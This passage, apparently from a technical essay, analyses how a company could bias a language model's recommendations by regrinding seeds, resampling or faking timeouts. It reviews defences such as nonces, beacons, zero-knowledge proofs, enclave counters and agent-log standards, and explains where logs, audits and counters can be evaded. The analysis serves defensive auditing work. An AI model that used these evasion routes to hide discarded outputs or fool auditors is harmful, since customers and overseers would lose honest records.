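2. The company returns a signed receipt with the order's number i, the exact prompt and the hash of a secret value kᵢ.
3. The customer replies with a random nonce c.
4. The company computes the seed H(kᵢ, c, i, prompt), runs the model and releases the answer together with kᵢ.
5. The customer checks kᵢ against the receipt and reruns the sampler or asks an auditor to do so.

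The customer sends the nonce c after the receipt but before the company discloses kᵢ, so neither side can steer the result alone. If c came before the receipt, the company could try values of kᵢ until it got a result it wanted, and if the company disclosed kᵢ before the customer chose c, the customer could do the same with nonces. The company doesn't need a VRF or a CSAR chain, because choosing kᵢ carefully gives it no advantage when the hash also includes a nonce it doesn't know in advance.

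The protection works only if the company cannot predict the customer's nonce. If the customer's software always sends zero, for example, the company can predict the seed and grind kᵢ or the prompt before it issues the receipt. The customer therefore has to generate the nonce with software that the company did not supply.

The two sides can also collude, which matters if anyone besides the customer has an interest in the result, such as suppliers B and C, the customer's shareholders or a regulator. The clerk who shares in A's commission could learn kᵢ from the company and try nonces until one gives A, which takes five attempts on average. Backes and colleagues point out the same flaw in a variant of CSAR that mixes incoming messages into the random values: two dishonest nodes can choose their messages to influence each other's results. They suggest a separate coin toss with the witnesses for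 every number. This would work if one witness were honest, but it takes several messages each time.

### Adding a future beacon value

A randomness beacon can replace those witnesses. After the customer has chosen c, the company publishes a timestamped hash of the receipt and the nonce. Both sides then wait for a beacon value selected by a rule fixed in advance, such as the first value at least two minutes after the hash, and include it in the seed. Even if the company and the clerk agreed on every other input, they would not know the result when the company published the hash.

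Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, used this method in a small randomised study comparing two ways of presenting a theory to a language model. The study needed 16 fair coin flips to assign the formats within 16 pairs of test slots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public beacon that publishes a value every minute. Panossian chose in advance the value due 120 minutes after a reference value, and sealed and timestamped the complete design before the chosen value appeared. A hash of the seal and the beacon value supplied the 16 bits. The rules allowed no substitute value or second draw, and the study would have stopped if the beacon value had failed verification.

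This fixed the date of the draw, but a researcher could seal several designs and carry out only the one with the most convenient assignment. Panossian discloses three abandoned sealing attempts before the final one. Abandoning a seal is harmless before the beacon value appears, but afterwards it amounts to discarding a draw. The study found no support for its hypothesis, so there is little reason to suspect a favourable selection.

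The company and the clerk could do the same by publishing hashes for ten versions of an order before the same beacon value is released, and later using one that gives A. This would succeed 89% of the time. Customers and auditors therefore need a rule that allows only one published hash per order, and a way to recognise two versions of the same order.

The beacon's operator might also reveal a value early or choose it. Keeping kᵢ and c in the hash limits this risk, because the operator would have to collude with both the company and the clerk to control the seed. The wait of a few minutes would be unacceptable in a chatbot conversation but hardly matters for a large purchase.

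### Noise that has to stay secret

All these protocols disclose the seed or a value that determines it, which would sometimes reveal too much. Backes, Fiore and Mohammadi (2013) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Accountable Computation* that accountable logs expose private data such as business secrets and signing keys. They propose using zero-knowledge proofs to show that a party computed its random values correctly. These proofs convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

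They also prove that CSAR's strongest guarantee, that its numbers look random even to the node that computes them, depends on treating the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function with no structure. Without that idealisation, a party that knows the secret can compute the number and so tell it from a truly random one, which would almost never match. Their weaker definition requires the numbers to look random only to those who don't know the seed, so it doesn't protect customers from a company that knows the seed and looks ahead.

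Differential privacy raises a similar problem. A statistical agency adds random noise to a published figure so that nobody can tell from it whether any one person is in the data. Suppose the true count is 1,000, the noise follows a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with scale 10, and the agency would prefer to publish at least 1,030. One honest draw gives such a figure with probability ½e⁻³, or 2.5%. An agency that draws 40 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. It could also falsify the count and blame the noise. It can't defend itself by disclosing the noise, because anyone could then subtract it and recover the exact count.

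In verifiable differential privacy, the agency and a verifier can generate the noise jointly. One method uses 400 random bits:

1. The agency commits to 400 secret bits bᵢ and proves in zero knowledge that each is 0 or 1.
2. The verifier then publishes 400 random bits cᵢ.
3. The noise is the number of positions where bᵢ and cᵢ differ, minus 200.

This noise has a standard deviation of √400/2 = 10. The agency can't choose it, because it committed to its bits first, and the verifier can't work it out without the bᵢ. Some commitment schemes let anyone add committed values without opening them. With such a scheme, the verifier adds the commitment to bᵢ where cᵢ is 0 and the commitment to 1 − bᵢ where cᵢ is 1. The verifier then adds a commitment to the true count, built from the respondents' commitments to their own answers. The agency opens only the total, which shows that the published figure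 is the count plus the agreed noise. The agency can still refuse to publish, but it can no longer blame a false figure on the noise.

### The nonce gap in FlashProve-Next

A company that sells access to a secret model has to hide more than a statistical agency does. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, November 2026) describes a system in which the provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts, sampling rule and sampling key. For each response, the provider can then produce a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a computation consistent with these commitments. The proof checks a random selection of computation steps and generated tokens. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, producing a proof and its supporting data took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating the response, and verification took 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song therefore expects providers to prove at most about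 1% of their responses.

The committed key generates the sampling noise from two nonces. The client supplies one of at least 128 bits, which prevents the provider from reusing an old response and its proof. The server draws the other, a fresh 256-bit nonce, for each attempt. Every attempt is valid because it uses the committed key and rule, so a provider that wants A can keep drawing server nonces until one gives A, and then prove only that attempt. Song lists this grinding as something the system does not protect against.

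The omission follows from the system's purpose. Song is mainly concerned with providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and a provider that grinds its nonce still pays for the full computation. That reasoning doesn't apply to the purchasing company, which cheats to earn a commission.

A provider can skew the output much more by choosing the nonce than by exploiting rounding. At temperature 1, with logits in 32-bit precision, Song's bound implies that rounding would let a provider raise A's share from 20% to at most about 20.4%. Choosing among ten nonces would let it raise that share to 89%.

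In long answers, the provider can also change only a few tokens. By default, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Suppose a 300-token recommendation names the supplier in a single token, and the provider replaces just that token. The 105 random token checks would miss the replacement about 70% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 691 checks, which would still miss it about 10% of the time.

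In one version of the system, the client or an auditor supplies an external seed that selects which steps to check. They release it only after the response has finished and they hold a hash that fixes the computation. The seed doesn't influence the sampling noise, so it prevents grinding of the audit but not of the answer.

Without the server nonce, a client could reuse its own nonce to make the server repeat the same noise, then learn about the model's secret logits from how the answers changed. Replacing the server nonce with a simple counter would keep the noise inputs distinct, but clients who saw the counter could estimate how many requests other customers were sending. A fix has to prevent both leaks without delaying the start of the response much.

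One possible change is for the provider to derive the server nonce from its committed key and the complete request, including the client's nonce. Different requests would then get different noise, and an exact repeat would normally get the same answer, so the provider would gain nothing by retrying. However, as with a VRF, the provider could still grind if it chose its key with a particular request in mind or colluded with the client. Small rounding differences between exact repeats might also reveal when two tokens had nearly equal scores.

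The provider could instead give each customer a numbered list of hashes of server nonces in advance, then use the nonces in order. The nonces would stay fresh, and a separate list for each customer would reveal nothing about anyone else's traffic. The provider would have to assign each request its position in the list before seeing the client's nonce, as with the company's receipts. Either change would need its own privacy proof.

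### Fresh samples from a quantum computer

In *Verifiable Random Sampling*, published in July 2026, Yeoh and colleagues replace the VRF with a physical source of randomness. A client hashes the latest block of a blockchain together with its input and a label for the session (the context). It uses the hash to generate random quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations for a quantum computer. A provider runs the circuits, measures the outputs and posts them to the blockchain within a time limit.

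A random circuit makes some output strings more likely than others, and a quantum computer mostly returns the likely ones. For circuits on n qubits, the verifier calculates

score = 2ⁿ × (average probability of the returned strings) − 1.

Ideal quantum sampling scores about 1, while guessing scores about 0. An ordinary computer could find the likely strings by simulating the circuits, but the time limit is meant to prevent this. A high score is therefore evidence that the outputs contain fresh randomness.

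The provider could still measure several times and post the output it prefers. To prevent this, the verifier uses a function called a randomness extractor to combine the posted output with a second random value, which stays secret until the provider has posted. The provider therefore can't tell which output would help it. If nobody trusts the verifier, the second value comes from the hash of the block that contains the response. The extractor's result is close to uniformly random and could serve as the seed for a language model.

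Yeoh and colleagues argue that with a fresh source of randomness, a client can't search for a good input in advance, because the same input gives a different result each time. This answers their objection to VRFs, but it also makes redrawing easier. Unlike with a VRF, each submission of the same input is another draw, so a client who could discard results would resubmit it until one was favourable.

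To prevent selective resampling, the protocol has the verifier accept only the first transcript (the posted record of a run) for a given input and context after a starting block that the verifier chooses. This works only if the verifier controls the input and context. The protocol also lets the client choose them, and such a client could run each attempt under a new context and present the one it liked.

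The security proof covers the case where the client and provider are dishonest but the verifier is honest. It assumes that no ordinary computer can achieve a high score much faster than by simulating the circuits, and it applies only to a restricted class of attackers. It also assumes that block producers report times honestly and that block hashes are hard to predict, although the scheme tolerates a bias of a few bits. Checking the score takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to simulate some of the circuits. Yeoh and colleagues suggest that the check could take less than one hour on a graphics processor if the provider used enough quantum computers in parallel.

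The quantum protocol seems excessive for ordinary purchases. Exchanging kᵢ, c and a beacon value needs only a few hashes, and the result is unpredictable as long as one of the three sources is honest. The quantum protocol would better suit a public lottery, where participants may not trust any supplier of random numbers.

None of these designs forces the company to release an answer after it has seen the result. Apart from that, they leave the following choices open:

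| Design | Remaining free choices |
|---|---|
| Company picks the seed | The seed itself |
| Company commits to seeds in advance | Which order gets which seed; wording and layout of the prompt |
| VRF of the request | Key; wording or order number; collusion with whoever writes the request |
| CSAR | Sequence of requests; dummy requests |
| Company secret plus customer nonce | Collusion between company and customer; predictable nonces |
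| Company secret, customer nonce and future beacon value | Several published versions of one order; choice of beacon value if no rule fixes it; collusion that includes the beacon's operator |
| Panossian's sealed study | Number of sealed designs |
| FlashProve-Next | Server nonce; a minority of tokens in a long answer |
| Verifiable random sampling | Input and context, if the client picks them; influence of block producers |

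## Records of requests, retries and refusals

A customer who suspects the purchasing company of redrawing will probably ask for its logs. The company can provide an unaltered file that shows one draw per order, because it never recorded the draws it discarded.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the writer made them. It is complete if it contains every event of the kind it covers. Signatures and hash chains like PeerReview's protect only integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents that also anchors its records on a blockchain, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

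Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better signatures would not help. Suppose the company claims that it made exactly one draw for every order in March. In one possible history, the claim is true and the draw for order 17 named A. In another, the first draw for order 17 named B, and the company deleted it and logged the next one, which named A. The two logs are identical, and every signature in both is valid. Any rule that accepts the claim in the first history also accepts it in the second, where it is false, so a rule that never errs must answer "undecidable". Refuting the claim takes only one authentic record of a second draw.

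Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents, call tools for them and write their logs. They added a hash chain to the log of a harness called aider, then made aider leave out a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. They also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

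Some of these logs already omit discarded outputs. The harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and asks for another, but records neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps, or similar ones, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Reading the logs more carefully doesn't help much. When Dai and colleagues asked two AI examiners whether logs were faithful, the first judged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. The second judged 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest logs.

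### Getting an independent count of runs

Zhao recommends having a second writer, outside the audited party's control, record the same events. In the paper's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. Dai and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with real agents, keeping a ledger of everything that passed between harness and model. In one test, comparing the ledger with the logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The model provider's own stored copies matched the ledger byte for byte.

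If the purchasing company rents its model, the provider's records could show that it made ten calls for one order, though customers would have to trust the provider to keep and disclose those records. But if callers can set the seed, the company could use its own copy of the model to find a seed that gives the output it wants, then make a single official call with that seed. The provider's log would be complete but show only one run, because the discarded draws were made on the company's own copy.

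Trusted hardware could keep the count instead. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and sign a statement about the run, called a quote. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes enclaves for services that pass requests on to language models, describes a quote that binds together the program, its input and its output. An attacker can't forge a quote for a run that never took place. However, the company's quote for its tenth run is genuine and doesn't record the other nine.

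The enclave would have to add a run number to each quote, and the owner must not be able to reset that number to an earlier value. Enclaves often save their encrypted state on the owner's disk. After the enclave signs a run 42 that names B, the owner could restart it from the state saved after run 41 and get another run 42 that names A. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training decision trees on private data, prevents such rollbacks by keeping a hash of the enclave's history in a separate store. The enclave updates the store before it starts training, and it stops if the store and the saved state don't match.

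Song objects that this approach requires trust in the chip maker's root keys, firmware and protection against side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example), and that it works only on certain chips. A second copy of the model can also defeat the counter. If the owner supplies the seed, the owner can test many seeds on an ordinary machine and give the enclave only the one that produced the preferred answer, so the counter advances by just one. The enclave therefore has to draw the seed itself, so that answers generated elsewhere carry no valid quote. Even then, a company with two enclaves has two counters, and an auditor who knows of only one will miss the draws on the other.

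Metering the computation doesn't depend on the company's records. Researchers have studied it mainly as a way to police agreements on AI training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters on the chip that would track clock cycles or similar activity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil outside the chip to measure the current flowing into a graphics processor. A detector fitted only to measurements of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when the operator had disguised it. However, the permitted work included inference, which is running a finished model, so the detector was not designed to flag extra draws, which are also inference.

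To find extra draws, an auditor would have to compare the total computation with the amount needed to produce the released answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with sensors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, which makes the expected total less certain. A large training run wouldn't fit within a small margin of error, but selective resampling might. A company that averages 4.5 draws on 1% of its orders and one on the rest uses only 3.5% more computation than an honest one. It could also make the extra draws on a computer that the auditor doesn't meter.

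### Making unlogged runs useless

Nobody needs to count the company's hidden runs if the company can't influence the seed. Suppose the seed for order 17 depends on the company's committed secret and on a nonce that the customer sent afterwards, and that this seed produces B. If the company runs the order on a hundred machines hidden from auditors, they will all return B, apart from rounding differences. If the company could choose the seeds, those runs would give it a hundred separate draws to select from.

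A log then only has to show that each order had one valid seed. This is much easier to check because customers know which orders they placed and have their own copies of the receipts, but have no copies of discarded draws.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that removes most of the freedom to produce different outputs through rounding. It uses routines unaffected by server load and fixes the type of graphics processor, the software container, the driver version and the decoding seed. Receipts name the processor type so that a verifier can rerun the request on the same type. A company that chose the seed could still resample selectively.

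### One entry per order

Once the company no longer controls the seed, its best remaining way to cheat is to submit the same request several times. For their spot-check audits, Lim and Yong address this by requiring an authenticated service to record exactly one set of commitments per request before the random challenge exists.

They stress that this uniqueness must hold for the request itself. A worker that registers many sets before a beacon value appears and picks one afterwards has the same advantage as one that grinds. At the 35% escape rate from their GPT-2 test, the chance that at least one of ten registered sets escapes is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or 98.7%. The worker also regains the advantage if it can choose which past beacon value to use, or if a retry counts as a new request. Their software doesn't include the registration service, so whoever deploys the protocol has to build it and customers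 have to trust it.

In a simple version for the purchasing company, the company and the customer both sign a list of consecutive order numbers. The company can't later drop order 17, because the customer's copy would show that it is missing. If the company issues a second receipt for order 17, its signature will be on both. This method relies on the customer to keep and check the receipts, and it fails if the customer's clerk colludes with the company.

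An independent custodian could guard against a dishonest clerk. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Emirdag (2026) proposes that operators send signed records of their agents' actions to such a custodian, which rejects any record whose number doesn't directly follow the previous one. Emirdag argues that a gap is evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the software that captures the records. But an attacker who drops an event before it is numbered leaves no gap. Each agent identifier also has its own chain, so a company could run one model under ten identifiers without leaving a gap in any chain. Emirdag acknowledges that the operator and the custodian can suppress any record if they collude.

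Retries need their own rule. Lim and Yong suggest binding each retry to the original request, much as some courts send a refiled case back to its first judge. If the retry also keeps the original seed, it can only finish the interrupted computation. This still leaves the problem of recognising a reworded request as a retry.

If evaluators cannot control the seed, a written retry policy is the next best safeguard. *GEMS-RAG* (2026), a study of a system that answers questions about engineering standards, repeated requests only after operational failures such as provider errors and corrupted outputs, never because an answer was wrong or scored badly. The evaluators kept the first valid answer and the record of the failure.

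One of its exceptions shows how hard it is to write a neutral policy. If an answer from Claude exceeded 16,000 tokens, the software retried once with a limit of 32,000. Suppose 10% of answers are that long and the retry uses fresh randomness. Only 10% of the retries will be long again, so long answers fall from 10% of the total to 1%. Retrying with the original seed would avoid this by letting the long answer finish.

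### Refusing after seeing the answer

Even with one entry and one seed per order, the company learns the answer before the customer does. It can run the model, see an unfavourable answer and report a technical failure. Block producers on Ethereum can do the same by withholding a block.

Cryptography alone can't fully remove this advantage. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, studied two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages. If one stops early, the other must still produce a result, so at each point it has a default bit to output if it hears nothing more. In the simplest case, one party wants heads and sees the result first. Half the time the result is heads, and the party accepts it. Otherwise it stops, and the other party tosses a replacement coin, which lands heads half the time. The first party's total chance of getting heads is therefore 3/4.

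More rounds of messages reduce the advantage but can't eliminate it. The two parties' defaults are independent before any messages and agree after the last one, so some exchange must bring them closer to agreement, and a party can exploit that exchange. A party that wants heads picks a round and works out its current default. If the default is heads, it sends one more message and then stops, and if the default is tails, it stops at once.

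Cleve averages the effect of 4r + 1 such strategies, where r is the number of rounds. They cover both parties, both results and every round. The attacker only runs the honest program and stops at a chosen moment, so it doesn't have to break any encryption. Bias here means the distance from a probability of one half. If honest parties always agree, the average bias is at least 1/(8r + 2), so at least one strategy achieves that much. Any such protocol needs at least 13 rounds to keep the possible bias below 1%.

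Cleve also gives a protocol that limits the bias. The parties toss r coins one after another and take the majority result. One party sees each coin first, and if it stops early, the other tosses the remaining coins alone. By stopping, a cheater can change only one coin it has already seen, and one coin decides the majority with a probability of order 1/√r. Cryptographers later reduced the bias to about 1/(4r), within a factor of about two of Cleve's limit. Their protocol hides which round settles the result, so neither party knows when stopping would help.

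The theorem applies when the honest party has to produce a result on its own. Commercial agreements can relax this requirement by treating a failure as a separate outcome with consequences. They can also include more parties, since bias can be made negligible when most participants are honest.

### Claimed timeouts

A deadline is the first requirement, because without one a company can delay an unwelcome answer indefinitely and never refuse it. What happens after the deadline determines whether a false timeout pays. The table assumes that the company always wants A and falsely reports a timeout whenever that helps:

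| After a timeout | Orders that go to A |
|---|---|
| The company must finish with the same seed | 20% |
| The order gets a new seed, once | 36% |
| The order gets a new seed, up to nine times | 89% |
| The order goes to B | 20% |
| The order goes to A | 100% |
| The customer cancels | 20% of all orders, 100% of completed ones |

A default outcome is therefore safe only if the company doesn't prefer it to the answers it might want to suppress. For example, sending failed orders to B protects against a company that favours A, but helps one that secretly favours B.

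If a timeout leads to a new seed, the customer can charge the company for each timeout. Suppose the company earns a commission of 100 on A. After seeing B or C, it has a 20% chance that the next seed gives A, so another draw is worth 20 on average. A penalty above 20 per timeout therefore makes retrying unprofitable, however many retries the rules allow. An honest company that fails on 1% of orders would pay about 0.2 per order. The penalty has to rise with the commission, which the customer may not know.

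A company could also limit itself to a few false timeouts. If it reports false timeouts on an extra 1% of orders and the customer resubmits them, A's overall share rises by 0.2 percentage points. The company gains much more by targeting large orders. With at most one false timeout per large order, A's share of those orders rises from 20% to 36%. If one order in 100 is large, the overall timeout rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, but 80% of large orders time out at least once. Customers should therefore count failures by order size as well as in total.

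The company's receipt allows a stronger test, because the rules can require the company to disclose the committed secret kᵢ even after a failure. An auditor with a copy of the model can then compute the answer that the customer never received, which Ethereum's observers can't do for a withheld block. The missing answer should be an A in about 20% of honest timeouts and in no false ones. If 31 timeouts were all honest, the chance that none of the missing answers was an A would be below 1 in 1,000. If only half the timeouts were honest, the auditor would need about 190 of them for similar evidence, or around 9,500 orders at a 2% timeout rate.

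The answer can affect whether a genuine timeout occurs. If the model writes longer explanations when it recommends B, orders that lead to B will miss a tight deadline more often. The auditor should allow for this before accusing anyone. A simpler solution is to let the customer use the answer the auditor computes, which removes any reason to fake a timeout. For that, someone other than the company must be able to run the model, and the company must disclose kᵢ or have deposited it with others in advance.

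Song's proof system lets providers publish refusal rules, deadlines and a log of outages. Customers could use the log to check whether a claimed failure affected everyone or only them. Song also sets a target for honest providers of at most one missing proof in about a million responses, so repeated missing proofs would need an explanation.

Auditors shouldn't rely on the company's own explanation for a failure. In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), an AI auditor tried to find where a fault had entered a simulated supply chain of six AI agents. In one set of runs, when none of the agents' reports named the right step, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases using the reports and 60.3% using the original documents. Deleting only the line in each report that gave the agent's suspicion raised the 4.1% to 45.2%. But when an agent had named the right step, the deletion lowered accuracy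 from 70.5% to 55.7%. A log entry of "timeout" could mislead an auditor in the same way, so the auditor should also get network records from someone other than the company.

### What the records reveal

Consecutive numbers reveal how much business a company does. A customer who gets order number 4,112 at nine o'clock and 9,112 at ten learns that the company took about 5,000 orders in that hour. Song rejects a visible counter for this reason. Emirdag likewise warns that sequence numbers and timestamps reveal how active an agent is, even to someone who can't read the records.

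A separate counter for each customer solves most of this problem. But a regulator or rival supplier checking all orders has no list of the company's customers, so the company could leave one out. A regulator could collect the separate lists in confidence and compare the totals with payments or tax records.

The company could instead publish a single hash each hour for a batch with a fixed number of slots, say 10,000, and fill the unused slots with random data. Each customer would get a proof that the batch includes their order, and outsiders would learn only that it held at most 10,000 orders. But the company could hide spare entries for the same order in the unused slots. A signed receipt that names one slot would stop the company from switching to another, unless the customer's clerk helped it.

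A hash doesn't always hide the text it was made from. Purchase orders often follow a predictable format, so an outsider could hash likely orders and look for a match. In *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, another IETF draft, Kamimura (2026) warns of this attack and suggests access controls, query limits and deletion after a set time. Mixing a long random value into each hash would prevent the guessing itself. Kamimura also forbids storing the original prompt in the log, so an auditor who wants to replay a request has to get the text from the customer.

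The log can omit the text of discarded answers, which may also contain private or harmful material. If the company redraws until it succeeds, the number of tries per order is enough to estimate how far it has moved from the reference policy. A hash of each discarded answer would let an auditor verify the text if the company later had to produce it.

### Current proposals for agent logs

Most proposals would log an agent's actions, but few would log the outputs it discarded. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures whether a log covers "policy-relevant actions", such as tool calls, database queries and approvals. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guidance usually requires, which include the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the operation and a timestamp, but not the number of tries. Guidance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on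 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to covering discarded outputs, because it calls for developers to log reasoning traces that include rejected plans.

| Proposal | What it records | Discarded draws |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditable Agents* | Actions relevant to a policy | Not unless they led to such an action |
| Emirdag | One record per "material action", such as a payment or contract | No |
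| Kamimura | Each request and its single outcome | No separate entry |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning | Rejected plans, but no explicit rule for whole outputs |

Kamimura's draft deals most directly with refusals. The system logs an ATTEMPT before its safety check and then exactly one outcome (DENY, GENERATE or ERROR), so the log would show any attempt without an outcome. But the purchasing company could log one ATTEMPT, draw ten answers and log one GENERATE, and the totals would still balance. It could also record each unwanted answer as an ERROR and start a new ATTEMPT, though this would leave extra records to count. The draft states that it can't detect unlogged generations. It makes the hash of the output optional and reports no known implementations by others.

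*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls its records "complete by construction" because every decision the architecture handles produces one. The records cover only decisions that pass through the architecture, so a sample drawn on another machine would leave no record.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events but, as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. The duty applies from December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2028 for products under Annex I. Two standards on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.
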